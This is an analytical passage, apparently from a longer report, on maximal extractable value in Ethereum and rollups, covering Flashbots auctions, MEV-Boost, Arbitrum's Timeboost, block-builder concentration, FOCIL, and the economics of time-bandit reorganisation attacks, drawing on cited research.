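Most trades on Ethereum still go through AMMs that execute one order at a time, which leaves plenty to extract. Since 2021, Ethereum's main response has been to organise the extraction through auctions that the network's developers and validators tolerate. Searchers and builders buy favourable positions in these auctions, and an upgrade now in testing would build one of them into Ethereum itself.

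### Flashbots and the miners

Flashbots opened its private auction in January 2021. Weintraub and colleagues describe how it worked:

1. A searcher spotted an opportunity and wrote a *bundle*, a list of transactions in a fixed order with a payment to the miner. A bundle could include a stranger's pending transaction.
2. The searcher sent the bundle to a *relay*, a server run by Flashbots, which passed it on to the participating miners.
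3. Each miner put the best-paying bundles in the block it was trying to add.
4. If that block succeeded, the whole bundle ran in order. Otherwise none of it ran and the searcher paid nothing.

Miners could read the bundles and might have copied profitable trades. To prevent this, Flashbots vetted the miners and threatened to ban any that altered a bundle. Joining cost miners almost nothing, and Weintraub and colleagues estimate that by May 2021 those taking part had 97.6 per cent of Ethereum's computing power.

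Keeping losing bids out of the blocks probably helped lower gas prices that spring, but the auction did nothing to stop sandwich attacks. Weintraub and colleagues counted about 1.02 million sandwiches between May 2020 and March 2022, of which 485,680 went through Flashbots. In the last four months of that period, Flashbots carried 81 per cent of sandwiches and the public mempool less than 6 per cent. Bundles also made the attack safer. When a bot bid in the mempool, the victim's order could fail after the bot had bought its tokens, whereas a bundle ran completely or not at all. Only 1.6 per cent of the Flashbots sandwiches lost money, and mistakes in the searchers' own code caused those losses.

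### MEV-Boost

In September 2022 Ethereum replaced its miners with validators. No more than 55 miners had produced Flashbots blocks in any month, but there were hundreds of thousands of validators, far too many to vet. Flashbots therefore released *MEV-Boost*, software that lets a validator sell its block without first seeing the contents.

1. Builders send complete blocks, made partly from searchers' bundles, to a relay, each with a bid for the proposer.
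2. The relay checks the blocks and shows the proposer only the bids and a short summary of each block, called a header.
3. The proposer signs the header with the highest bid.
4. The relay publishes the full block.

A proposer can read the trades only after it has signed for the block. To steal them, it would have to sign a second block for the same slot and lose part of its deposit. But the relay sees everything, so builders have to trust it not to leak their trades. Proposers also have to trust it to publish the block they have signed for.

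### Burglary by auction

Flashbots said it aimed to make MEV visible, open its extraction to anyone, and spread the benefits. Its supporters argued that somebody would always extract MEV, and that an orderly auction was better than bidding wars that clogged the network. Some added that miners needed the money because a coming change to Ethereum's fees would cut their income. If the auction were shut down, miners could still make private deals.

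In *Miners, Front-Running-as-a-Service Is Theft*, Juels, Eyal and Kelkar (2021) compared this to a city that auctions the right to mug people and burgle their homes, where the burglars become more professional and the city can spend the proceeds on police. The dispute divided the people who had first measured MEV. Juels co-wrote *Flash Boys 2.0* with its lead author, Phil Daian, who co-founded Flashbots.

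Juels and colleagues also made an argument that doesn't depend on calling extraction theft. They credit it to Ed Felten of Princeton and Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum. Felten argued that the auction imposes a cost on users that no one has set at a sensible level and the community never agreed to. Juels and colleagues also feared that accepting the auction would weaken efforts to find real remedies, such as fair ordering and encryption, though they conceded that some MEV might be unavoidable. The article discloses that Juels was working on transaction ordering for another company, Chainlink Labs.

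There is some evidence for the supporters' claim about visibility. Flashbots published the bundles that miners had used, so Weintraub and colleagues could count them. Two rival channels, Taichi and Eden, published nothing comparable. But hidden extraction continued alongside the auction. About 13 per cent of sandwiches between November 2021 and March 2022 went through other private channels. Two mining pools also seem to have made sandwich attacks themselves, although Weintraub and colleagues found only 151.

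The burglary comparison fits sandwich attacks better than useful arbitrage. For sandwich attacks, the early results mostly support the critics. Bystanders benefited when the bidding wars ended, but the victims did not.

The argument resumed in June 2026, when Bastian Aue, an executive at the Ethereum Foundation, which funds much of the network's development, posted about it on X. NewsBTC's *Ethereum Foundation Executive Says MEV Is Becoming Crypto's Next Cypherpunk Fight* (2026) reports that Aue described harmful MEV as a threat to Ethereum's neutrality and a problem for the protocol itself, rather than a side issue for traders and infrastructure firms. The article paraphrases his posts, which were one executive's comments and not official Foundation policy.

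### Giving some of it back

An auction can also pay the user whose order created the opportunity. The user sends the order privately to a service, which lets searchers bid for the right to trade just after it (*backrunning*) but not before it. The user receives part of the winning bid. Flashbots has run one such service, MEV-Share, since 2023.

In the earlier example, a user spent 100,000 USDC in a pool that started at 2,000 USDC per ether, and received 47.62 ETH when no bot interfered. That purchase raises the pool's price to 2,205. If ether still costs 2,000 elsewhere, a searcher can buy 47.62 ETH there for 95,238 USDC and sell it to the pool for 100,000, a profit of about 4,760 USDC. Suppose competition raises the winning bid to 4,500 USDC and the service returns 90 per cent of it to the user. That refund of 4,050 USDC lowers the average price they paid from 2,100 to about 2,015.

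This is the best case for a sanctioned market, because the arbitrage is useful and the user gets most of the money. This outcome depends on several searchers competing for the trade, since a lone bidder has little reason to offer much. The service must also keep the order secret from anyone who could trade ahead of it. Private channels don't always keep orders secret, and some privately sent trades have been sandwiched.

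Flashbots has tried to replace some of that trust with hardware. Searchers run their programs in a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read. These programs can see private orders, but the system lets them trade only after those orders and stops them from sending the information out.

### Rollups without a good auction

On rollups that hide pending orders, arbitrage bots rely on speculative transactions, because a competitor has probably taken any opportunity by the time the block is published. These transactions check prices at dozens of AMMs, trade if they find a profitable difference, and otherwise stop.

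Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, published in June 2025, follows one such bot on the rollup Base. One of its successful arbitrages made 12 cents and cost 2 cents in fees. For every success, the bot sent about 350 transactions that found nothing. It used about 132 million gas per successful arbitrage, although the simplest arbitrages need only about 200,000.

Flashbots reports that these bots used more than half of the gas on several rollups while paying less than 10 per cent of the fees. Its detailed figures for Base in February 2025 show that the bots used 56 per cent of the gas and paid 14 per cent of the fees, so the headline claim understates their share of fees there. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base raised its capacity by 11 million gas per second, and the bots used nearly all of the increase.

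Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, model the bots' decision. In a simple case, a block with room to spare contains arbitrage worth r, and bots send n attempts that land in random positions. Each attempt uses s units of gas at a price of g. The first attempt after a user's trade takes the profit, and an opportunity goes uncollected only if no attempt follows it, which has a probability of 1/(n + 1). Each attempt therefore earns r/(n + 1) on average. Bots add attempts until the last one only breaks even:

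$$\frac{r}{n+1} = s\,g \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{r}{s\,g} - 1$$

If the block contains $10 of arbitrage and each attempt costs 2 cents, bots send 499 attempts. Doubling the gas price reduces this to 249. In both cases the bots spend nearly the whole $10 on fees, so the rollup collects most of the profit. The attempts waste computation, because every computer that keeps a copy of the ledger has to run all of them. Actual bots may keep more than the model predicts, because it assumes that anyone can compete, whereas Flashbots found that two operators produced over 80 per cent of the spam on Base.

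Wang and colleagues put the bots' share of gas on Base at 37 per cent in the 30 days before 18 June 2025, well below Flashbots' 56 per cent for February. Flashbots counts a transaction as spam if it checks AMM prices at least four times and moves no tokens, while Wang and colleagues also include bots that look for loans to liquidate. Their broader definition should produce a higher share, so the dates probably explain more of the difference than the definitions do. Flashbots found that ordinary use of Base began to catch up after February, as trading in meme coins declined.

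The two disagree more about the implications. Flashbots calls MEV "the dominant limit to scaling blockchains" and recommends explicit auctions combined with its sealed hardware. Flashbots builds such auctions, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Wang and colleagues find that spam takes a growing share of each addition to capacity if demand stays the same, but that its overall share levels off when capacity grows along with demand. They favour setting a minimum gas price and capping capacity below the level that would fit every user. Two of them work at Category Labs, which develops Monad, a blockchain with such a minimum.

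Base has tried both remedies. On 18 June 2025 it cut its target for gas per block from 70 million to 50 million. Over the next 30 days, spam fell by 34 per cent and other use by 24 per cent, so the cut also affected much ordinary activity. Base later raised its minimum price in several steps, and daily spam fell by 28 per cent between October 2025 and February 2026. Other causes may have contributed, but a rollup can apparently remove a good deal of spam without an auction.

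### Timeboost

On 17 April 2025 Arbitrum introduced its own auction, *Timeboost*, which sold a head start over other traders. Felten and Mahimna Kelkar, who had both criticized Flashbots in 2021, helped write a 2023 paper behind the design. Their positions conflict less than they seem to, because Arbitrum keeps pending orders private. A buyer got a faster connection but couldn't read anyone's order and sandwich it.

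*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025) describes the auction, in which each round's winner got sole use of an express lane for 60 seconds while Arbitrum delayed everyone else's transactions by 200 milliseconds. Bids were sealed, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. The money went to the Arbitrum DAO, an organisation whose rules and spending are decided by votes of Arbitrum's token holders.

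In a revised version with data to 13 April 2026, Messias and Torres count 494,608 auctions, which raised 2,442.84 ETH, or about $7.1 million. That is less than some people had hoped. When Timeboost launched, Blockworks cited an estimate that searchers on Arbitrum had extracted $29.3 million in March 2025 alone.

Three bidders won 99.74 per cent of the auctions. They were two trading firms, Selini Capital and Wintermute, and Kairos, a service that resells access to the lane one transaction at a time.

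| Winner | Share of auctions | Paid to Arbitrum | Arbitrage profit made through its lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selini Capital | 45.7% | 1,009 ETH | 2,648 ETH |
| Wintermute | 31.7% | 1,079 ETH | 2,267 ETH |
| Kairos | 22.3% | 301 ETH | 666 ETH (mostly its customers') |

The payments come to about 43 per cent of the measured profits before deducting the cost of the lane. The true percentage is probably lower, because Messias and Torres count only some of the arbitrage.

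The length of the rounds favoured large firms. A small searcher with one good trade had to outbid a firm that expected to make dozens of trades in the same minute, even though the winner typically used the lane in only about a tenth of the blocks. One trader wrote on Arbitrum's forum that the only rational choice against Wintermute was to stop bidding.

Timeboost's effect on spam is less clear than the paper's title suggests. About 30 per cent of express-lane transactions failed, and Messias and Torres conclude that Timeboost moved spam into the lane instead of removing it. But the failure rate across Arbitrum fell slightly after the launch, from 13.8 to 12.6 per cent. Failures are also an imperfect measure of spam, because a transaction in which a bot checks prices, finds no profitable trade and stops can count as a success.

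Kairos had the highest failure rate of the three, at 40.8 per cent. In one block, the first two of its six transactions succeeded and the other four failed. All six succeeded when Messias and Torres reran each one separately at the start of the block. Kairos had apparently approved them one by one without checking whether they would interfere with each other. Its customers paid it nothing for failed transactions, so they could send spam through the lane for free.

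Resale also reduced the auction's revenue. In February 2026 Wintermute and Selini began to buy much of their access from Kairos. *When Ahead-of-Time Allocation Fails* (Öz, Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) found that both firms still bid in most rounds, but much lower than before. Because the winner pays the second-highest bid, Arbitrum's revenue fell from about 63 per cent of the top bid to about 15 per cent. On a top bid of $30, it would have collected about $19 before the change and $4.50 after.

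Öz and colleagues found that the searchers' total surplus hardly changed after the switch, even though each moment in the lane could now go to whichever trader could use it best. The main effect was therefore to leave less of that surplus for Arbitrum. A sealed second-price auction needs at least two serious bidders, and the two firms that had supplied the competition could now share an intermediary. The data doesn't show that they agreed to do this.

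Arbitrum tried to restore its revenue by raising the minimum bid from 0.001 to 0.0075 ETH on 18 February, but it reversed the change a week later. In April it switched to a minimum that it recalculated every minute, according to Offchain Labs' *Announcement of Dynamic Reserve Price Change*.

### Back to bidding with fees

By June, Offchain Labs wanted to end Timeboost. In its proposal, *Transition Arbitrum One ordering policy to Priority Gas Auctions* (2026), the company blamed high barriers to entry and the one-minute rounds, which don't suit traders who need to update prices constantly. Entropy, a firm that advises the DAO, supported the proposal and said revenue had fallen to about $2 million a year. It estimated that Timeboost collected 1.74 per cent of the revenue from arbitrage between decentralised exchanges, compared with 28.83 per cent for MEV-Boost on Ethereum and 7.34 per cent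 for priority fees on Base. The comparison is harsh on Timeboost because it excludes trades against centralised exchanges, which made up most of its buyers' trading.

Timeboost was due to close on 23 September 2026, after 17 months. Arbitrum's *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61* gives the same date for the start of its replacement, a priority gas auction. Flashbots set out to replace this kind of auction on Ethereum. Arbitrum's *Introduction to PGA (Priority Gas Auctions)* explains that the operator collects transactions for 125 milliseconds and then processes those with the highest priority fees first. Bots can't see each other's bids, so they can't keep outbidding each other as they did in 2018.

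A transaction that misses a round moves up the queue without paying more. If the last transaction included had priority p, each transaction left waiting gains p/4 in priority. If p stays steady, a user who pays no priority fee catches up with the lowest-paying bidder after four rounds, or half a second.

Forum members asked whether the new system would expose users to sandwich attacks. Offchain Labs replied that such attacks "were not and are not possible" because pending orders are private. That claim is too strong, because Base also hides pending orders and ranks them by fee, and Heimbach and colleagues still found sandwiches there, though none on Arbitrum. Users rely on the operator to keep orders secret and follow the published rules.

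Fee bidding may not get rid of spam either. Wang and colleagues' model predicts less spam when early positions cost more, but an arbitrage bot needs the position just after a particular user's trade. It can't bid for that position if it can't see the trade, so its operator still has a reason to send many attempts in case one lands there.

### Building the auction into Ethereum

Ethereum, by contrast, is moving toward making proposer-builder separation part of its protocol. MEV-Boost is optional software that relies on trusted relays. Under a proposal called EIP-7732, builders would put down deposits and send signed bids, and a builder whose bid was accepted would owe the proposer the money even if it failed to deliver the block's transactions. A committee of validators would vote on whether the transactions had arrived on time. Proposers could then sell blocks without trusting a relay, although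 they could still use one.

EIP-7732 is part of an upgrade called Glamsterdam. In April, the Ethereum Foundation acknowledged in *Checkpoint #9* (2026) that EIP-7732 was "proving to be trickier than anticipated". Glamsterdam reached its first public test network, Sepolia, on 6 October. Developers then postponed its launch on a second, Hoodi, because a security company had found existing projects that would become vulnerable when gas charges changed, a problem unrelated to block auctions (van der Wijden, 2026, *EIP-8037/EIP-8038 Glamsterdam*). *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported on 1 December that the Hoodi launch is now set for 15 December 2026 and that there is no date for Ethereum itself.

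The change would reduce the risk, created by MEV-Boost, that a relay might steal a block or fail to publish it. It would also make the sale of blocks much harder to undo. Arbitrum could drop Timeboost after a vote because one operator orders its transactions. Ethereum would need another network-wide upgrade to remove a built-in auction, and the auction pays the validators who would have to adopt that upgrade.

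EIP-7732 does not stop a builder from including a sandwich attack. FOCIL, the main feature planned for the upgrade after Glamsterdam, would let validators require a block to include certain transactions, but the builder would still choose their order.

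## Why did block production become concentrated?

Anyone can enter Ethereum's block auctions as a builder, but on one day in June 2026, three of the 16 active builders listed on Rated's public dashboard, *PBS Landscape*, made 96 per cent of the blocks. Proposer-builder separation (PBS) was meant to let builders specialise, because concentration among validators seemed the greater danger.

### The intended trade

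Finding MEV takes skill, fast computers and good connections. If validators had to find it themselves, the most skilled would earn more on each deposit than someone running a single validator at home. They could reinvest the difference, and other people would give them deposits to manage. Over time a few operators might hold most of the stake, and with it most of the votes on which blocks count.

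Proposer-builder separation (PBS) lets a home validator sell the right to build its block instead of building it itself. Builders' bids don't depend on who is selling, so *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* describes validators' access to MEV as uniform. It also cites a proof that validators' rewards stay equal only if the auction is competitive.

Validators who use MEV-Boost give up control over what goes into their blocks, because they sign each block before they can read it. Hundreds of thousands of validators still take turns proposing blocks, but a handful of builders choose the transactions in them.

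### How one order can win every auction

Suppose builders A and B both receive public orders that pay 0.05 ETH per block. For every block, one trader also sends an order that pays 0.02 ETH to A only. B can't bid more than 0.05 ETH without losing money, so A can win by bidding slightly more. A wins every auction, although its blocks are worth only 40 per cent more than B's.

A trading bot with orders that pay 0.01 ETH per block has to choose where to send them. If it sends them only to B, B's block is worth 0.06 ETH and still loses, so the orders never go through. The bot can send them to both builders or only to A.

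| Who has which orders | A's block | B's block | Proposer gets | A keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have only public orders | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A also has the trader's order | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| The bot sends its orders to both | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| The bot sends its orders only to A | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

If both builders have the bot's orders, competition passes the whole 0.01 ETH to the proposer. If only A has them, A keeps that money and can refund most of it to the bot. An exclusive deal therefore benefits both A and the bot at the proposer's expense. B would also now have to lose 0.03 ETH to win a block, which gives the next bot even more reason to choose A.

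*Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, in which a builder needs distinctive orders to profit but gets them only once it has a large market share. Across nearly 1.2 million blocks from October 2023 to March 2024, builders with more varied sources of orders won more blocks, and those with exclusive sources were more profitable. Variety probably matters because real orders, unlike the trader's in the example, don't appear in every block.

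Traders also have reason to choose one builder because sending a strategy to ten means trusting all ten not to copy or leak it. *From Competition to Centralization* (2024) attributes exclusive deals largely to the lack of a way to distribute orders privately without such trust. In its model of the auction, the market stays competitive if all builders are equally fast and receive the same orders.

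### From many builders to a few

*Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the market to the launch of MEV-Boost, which now produces more than 92 per cent of Ethereum's blocks.

| Period | Source | Share of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Zhang, Liu and colleagues | No builder above 20% |
| Oct 2023 – Mar 2024 | *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* | beaverbuild, rsync and Titan, about 80% |
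| Sept 2024 | Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Titan and beaverbuild, 87.7% |
| One day in June 2026 | Rated | Titan 50.6%, BuilderNet 29.9%, Quasar 15.5% |

BuilderNet is a shared builder in which several operators pool their orders. One day is a small sample, but Talos' *state of the network 356* gives Titan a similar share, 47.6 per cent.

Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market of many tiny firms. The June 2026 shares give about 0.37, the same as a market of 2.7 equally large builders. In September 2024, the figure must have been at least 0.38. The index has changed little, although the market now has one leading builder instead of two.

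Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that for most of 2023, builders competed on better algorithms for assembling blocks, but rivals could study and copy the improvements because finished blocks are public. From October 2023, they argue, exclusive orders became the main advantage, and concentration rose sharply.

### Finding the exclusive orders

Exclusive deals are private, so researchers have to infer them from payments. Zhang, Liu and colleagues grouped all Ethereum transactions from September 2023 to August 2025 into 164,249 order flows, each consisting of the transactions sent to one contract. A flow that pays Titan half its money isn't suspicious if Titan makes half the blocks. They therefore measured how far each flow's payments departed from builders' market shares, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

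$$D = \sum_b p_b \ln \frac{p_b}{q_b}$$

Here p is the fraction of the flow's payments that go to builder b, and q is b's share of the market. If p equals q for every builder, D is zero. In a market of two builders, D is about 0.49 for a flow that sends 95 per cent of its payments to a builder with half the market. If that builder had 1 per cent of the market, D would be about 4.2. Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave more weight to flows that paid more, so that a few chance transactions wouldn't be mistaken for a deal.

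Researchers identified 75 exclusive flows, which supplied 71 per cent of builders' revenue from trading. Some small builders also had exclusive flows. One arbitrage contract paid 5,715 ETH and sent over 97 per cent of its volume to a builder called "I can haz block?". That builder stayed small, so exclusive orders alone were apparently not enough to make a builder large.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also compared each builder's daily market share with its income from exclusive flows, and treated the correlation as evidence of causation. This evidence is weak because a builder that wins more blocks for any reason will also collect more from its exclusive partners. The correlation broke down for Titan and beaverbuild after October 2024, which the researchers attribute to searchers favouring builders that already win often.

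The newest data comes from Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026), in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II*. They work for Greenfield, an investment firm with a stake in Titan's parent company. They found that 12 of the 50 addresses that paid the most in priority fees over 30 days made over 75 per cent of their payments in Titan's blocks. BuilderNet appeared to have one exclusive partner, the trading firm SCP.

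Titan made about half of the blocks but received 80 to 85 per cent of *builder surplus*, the money left with builders after they pay proposers. Builders may later refund some of this surplus to the traders who sent the orders, so it isn't the same as profit. But Titan's larger share of it shows that valuable orders are even more concentrated than blocks.

### Scale, subsidies and builders that trade

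Builders revise their bids throughout the 12-second slot as new orders arrive. *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race*, a post on the Flashbots forum, finds that the number of competitive bids at the largest relay tripled from January 2023, growing by 73 per cent a year. Handling more bids takes more computing power, and much of the cost of that power is the same however many blocks a builder wins. If servers cost $1 million a month, a builder with half the market pays about $9 per block it wins, while one with 1 per cent pays about $460.

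A new builder can buy market share by bidding more than its blocks are worth. Rosenmayr and Samadi report that builders took a loss on 70 to 82 per cent of blocks around September 2025, when Quasar and BuilderNet were trying to grow. Titan had done the same earlier. Quasar later specialised in blocks that earn almost nothing, and it held a 15.5 per cent share in June. Entry is therefore still possible, but entering the profitable part of the market looks much harder.

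Some builders also trade for themselves, as SCP did with beaverbuild and Wintermute with rsync. These builders always have at least one source of exclusive orders, and they can include the full value of their own trades in their bids. The builder bobTheBuilder appears to receive all the profit from one large sandwich bot, which Rosenmayr and Samadi take as a hint that the same team runs both. *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* cites research showing that builders with their own high-frequency trading do best when prices are volatile, because arbitrage against centralised exchanges is worth more then.

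### What a few builders and relays can do

The clearest case of censorship began the month before Ethereum adopted MEV-Boost, when the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where funds came from. Flashbots' *Merge Anniversary* recounts that many relays, including Flashbots' own, refused blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions. Validators that used those relays couldn't add the transactions themselves. When MEV-Boost launched, the Flashbots relay was the only one that accepted bids from any builder.

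Censorship of this kind usually delays a transaction instead of stopping it. If builders with a combined share c refuse a transaction and everyone else accepts it, the average wait is

$$\frac{1}{1-c}$$

blocks. With the June 2026 shares, a refusal by Titan alone would mean an average wait of two blocks, or 24 seconds. If the three largest builders all refused, the wait would be about 25 blocks, or five minutes. That could be too long for a borrower trying to add collateral before a liquidation.

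Concentration also weakens the competition that is supposed to pass money to validators. Rosenmayr and Samadi find that Titan's surplus rose from about 30 per cent of what it paid validators in mid-2025 to more than 80 per cent in 2026, compared with about 20 per cent for most other builders. They exclude one extreme event in March 2026, when someone entered a swap incorrectly through the website of the lender Aave and Titan ended up with a surplus of $34 million.

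Ordinary users have little influence over this. Banana Gun and Maestro, which trade for people through the messaging app Telegram, send most of their customers' orders to Titan. Any refund would go first to these services, and refunds are hard to trace on the blockchain, so customers can't easily check whether they receive a share.

Rosenmayr and Samadi argue that Titan's position isn't permanent, because traders can leave a builder whenever another offers better service. Several did leave beaverbuild, but Maestro and Wintermute both moved to Titan, which we would also expect if success attracts more orders.

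### Forcing transactions into blocks

FOCIL (*fork-choice enforced inclusion lists*) would use the large number of validators as a defence against censorship. Thiery, d'Amato and colleagues, in *EIP-7805*, set out the procedure, which works roughly like this:

1. In each slot, the protocol selects a committee of validators. Each member publishes a list of transactions it can see in the mempool.
2. The next proposer and the validators who will vote on its block collect the lists.
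3. Whoever builds the block must include the listed transactions.
4. Validators vote for the block only if it satisfies the lists they have stored.

The Ethereum Foundation's *focil-devnet-0 spec* sets the committee at 16 members. If a fraction h of all validators would list a particular transaction, the chance that at least one committee member lists it is

$$1-(1-h)^{16}$$

The chance in each slot is 97 per cent if only one validator in five is willing and 81 per cent if only one in ten is, so the transaction would still get through quickly.

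FOCIL would limit what a dominant builder can do without making that builder less dominant. It protects only transactions that committee members can see, so it doesn't cover an order sent privately to one builder. It also doesn't prevent exclusive deals.

Some people object to the obligation FOCIL places on validators. Ameen Soleimani, who founded the privacy service Privacy Pools, argues that FOCIL's benefits are overstated and that it creates legal risks for American validators, according to DL News' *Ethereum devs lock-in controversial censorship resistance proposal for coming Hegota upgrade*. Developers had already moved FOCIL out of the Glamsterdam upgrade to keep it manageable, as the Ethereum Foundation's *checkpoint 8* (2026) explains. FOCIL is now due to be included in the Hegotá upgrade, but the upgrade's official page, *Hegotá*, gives no date.

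### Sharing the orders

BuilderNet tries to remove the advantage of exclusive orders by sharing them. Flashbots, beaverbuild and the software company Nethermind launched it. Each operator runs the same block-building software inside sealed hardware that hides the orders from the operator. In 2025 beaverbuild, which then had about 40 per cent of the market, said it would close its own builder and move its order-flow relationships to BuilderNet.

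Many of its partners didn't follow. Maestro eventually moved to Titan, and jaredfromsubway, a prominent sandwich bot, began sending its orders to all the main builders. SCP stayed, but its share of arbitrage payments fell. Rosenmayr and Samadi blame BuilderNet's slower hardware and its standard software, which kept operators from adding their own improvements or offering custom services. They conclude that the move greatly strengthened Titan by removing its main rival. Their firm has a stake in Titan's parent company, which is a reason to be cautious about their explanation, though the movement of orders is visible in public data.

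BuilderNet still has a substantial share of blocks. *Boost+* (2026) notes that BuilderNet lacks a formal way to align participants' incentives or encourage better algorithms. Zhang, Liu and colleagues add that its special hardware makes entry harder and that operators who cooperate don't bid against one another. A shared builder with most of the market could therefore keep bids low too.

A ban on exclusive deals would be hard to enforce. Refunds can take place off the blockchain, and a trader could send orders to every builder but to its favourite first. A firm that owns both a searcher and a builder doesn't need a deal.

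Another proposal, *relay block merging*, would make exclusivity matter less. The relay would append to the winning block transactions that only a losing builder had received, provided they didn't conflict with the block. In the earlier example, the bot could send its orders to B and still get them into A's block. But merging wouldn't help much with arbitrage that has to come first in the block, and it would give the relay more power.

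### Would it have happened anyway?

Block production was already specialised and unequal before PBS. The few dozen miners who made Flashbots blocks relied on searchers to find the profit. Without PBS, searchers might have made exclusive deals with large staking companies instead of with builders.

Still, PBS probably made block building more concentrated than it would otherwise have been. A staking company with 20 per cent of the validators gets to propose only about one block in five, however good its orders are, while a builder can compete for every block. Zhang, Liu and colleagues similarly say that PBS removed a natural barrier to monopoly, the dispersion of validators.

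PBS was supposed to prevent the ownership of stake from becoming concentrated, which would have happened more slowly than concentration among builders. Suppose a skilled validator earns 5 per cent a year and an unskilled one 3.5 per cent, and both reinvest everything. After 20 years, the skilled validator's stake will have grown by a third relative to the other's. Depositors moving to the better-paying operator could speed this up considerably. Concentrated stake would also be more dangerous and harder to undo than concentrated building, because a dominant builder has no vote on which blocks count and can lose its orders within months.

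Block production has also been concentrated on other blockchains. On BNB Smart Chain, the largest of nine builder brands has 46.57 per cent of the market, according to *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026). Blockworks Research's *Solana's Block Building Wars* reports that Jito had a near-monopoly on Solana until a competitor, Harmonic, appeared in late 2025. These cases suggest that the details of Ethereum's auction aren't the main cause, but both chains also have specialist builders, so they don't show what would happen without such builders.

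*From Competition to Centralization* finds a competitive outcome when builders have equal access to orders, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues go further than their evidence when they call builder concentration an inevitable outcome of the current form of proposer-builder separation (PBS). But traders and builders can both profit by making access unequal.

A dominant builder can offer all validators the same low bids, so it doesn't immediately undermine equality among them. But the further those bids fall below a block's value, the more a large staking company can gain by building its own blocks or negotiating a private deal, neither of which a person with one validator at home can easily do.

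## Can extractable value make it pay to rewrite the blockchain's history?

The searchers and builders described so far profit from blocks that the network has not yet accepted. Miners and validators also decide which accepted blocks stay in the ledger, so one of them could try to replace a recent block and take the profit it contained. If that paid often enough, users could never be sure that a completed trade would not be reversed.

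### How a chain settles on one history

Two miners sometimes find valid blocks at almost the same moment, and different parts of the network receive different ones first. Every computer therefore follows a *fork-choice rule*, which picks one chain from several valid ones. Under *proof of work*, which Bitcoin uses and Ethereum used until 2022, miners race to solve a computing puzzle, and the rule picks the chain that took the most work, which is usually the longest. When a chain with more work appears, computers switch to it and discard any blocks it leaves out, which is called a *reorganisation*, or reorg.

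Konstantopoulos and Buterin (2021), writing while Ethereum still had miners, explain that network delays caused short reorganisations all the time, and that bad luck occasionally caused reorganisations of two to five blocks. A miner can also cause one on purpose by building on an older block until its own branch is the longest. The new branch can include the same users' trades, with the miner's orders in the profitable positions.

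### Paying for an attack with old profits

Daian and colleagues call rewriting the blockchain's history for profit a *time-bandit attack*. The attacker can look back through the ledger and pick out the trades that turned out well, whereas an ordinary bot has to spot an opportunity before the next block.

In their example, a token's price on an AMM jumps from $1 to $3 after a day in which people bought 1 million tokens at the old price. The attacker rewrites that day's history to make all those purchases itself, then sells the tokens at $3 for a gain of $2 million. Rewriting a day takes more computing power than all the other miners have combined. In March 2019, a website that tracked such costs put the price of renting that much power at about $1.78 million, so the attacker would have made a profit of about $220,000.

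The example is optimistic for the attacker in some ways. Selling a million tokens would push their price down, and buyers might disappear once they learned somebody had rewritten a day of history. A quoted rental price also doesn't mean that enough computing power was available to rent. But the example leaves out the ordinary block rewards that a successful attacker would collect.

Replacing a single block takes much less work, and some single blocks contained large profits. In one block that Daian and colleagues found, a bot made 101.6 ETH from an error in an exchange's pricing formula, while the reward for adding the block was 3 ETH.

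### When is it worth trying?

Let *a* be a miner's share of all computing power, and suppose its branch is *z* blocks behind. Each new block belongs to this miner with probability a and to somebody else with probability 1 − a. Let q be the chance of ever gaining one block on the others. Either the miner finds the next block, or it falls further behind and has to gain two, so q = a + (1 − a)q². For a miner with less than half the power, the solution is q = a/(1 − a). Overtaking means gaining z + 1 blocks, so a miner that never gives up succeeds with probability

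$$\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{z+1}$$

A miner who has 30 per cent of the mining power and is one block behind has about a 0.18 chance of ever overtaking the existing chain. A miner with more than half the power always succeeds eventually, which is why people call this a 51 per cent attack.

Never giving up can be very expensive, because blocks on a losing branch earn little or nothing. Take a more cautious miner that starts one block behind and quits as soon as anyone else finds a block. It has to find the next two blocks itself, which happens with probability a². It then collects the prize V and two block rewards, each worth R. The attempt lasts 1 + a blocks on average, and honest mining would have earned aR per block. Trying therefore pays if

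$$a^2(V+2R) > a(1+a)R \quad\Rightarrow\quad V > \frac{1-a}{a}\,R$$

| Share of computing power | Chance of ever overtaking from 1 block behind | From 6 blocks behind | Prize that justifies the cautious attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.00002% | 9 block rewards |
| 20% | 6.3% | 0.006% | 4 |
| 30% | 18% | 0.3% | 2.3 |
| 40% | 44% | 5.9% | 1.5 |

The 101.6 ETH arbitrage was worth 34 block rewards. By this measure, any miner with more than about 3 per cent of the mining power should have tried to take it, provided no other miner tried too.

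*A²MM* (Zhou, Qin and Gervais, 2021) cites a more detailed model by the same researchers, in which a miner with 10 per cent of the mining power would fork Ethereum for a prize worth more than four block rewards. (Elsewhere they give the miner's share as 5 per cent.) Ethereum also paid miners something for many of the blocks that lost such races, so a failed fork cost them less than in the calculation above.

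*Extracting Godl [sic] from the Salt Mines* (2022) used that threshold to look for blocks worth replacing in 12 days of Ethereum history. In two blocks, the MEV that went to the miner exceeded four times the block reward, so a rival could have profited just by mining the same contents again. In four blocks, the total MEV passed the threshold, but a rival would have had to substitute its own trades to collect all of it. The study found no trace of an attack and predicted that attacks were "only a matter of time", but Ethereum stopped using miners six months later.

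### Undercutting

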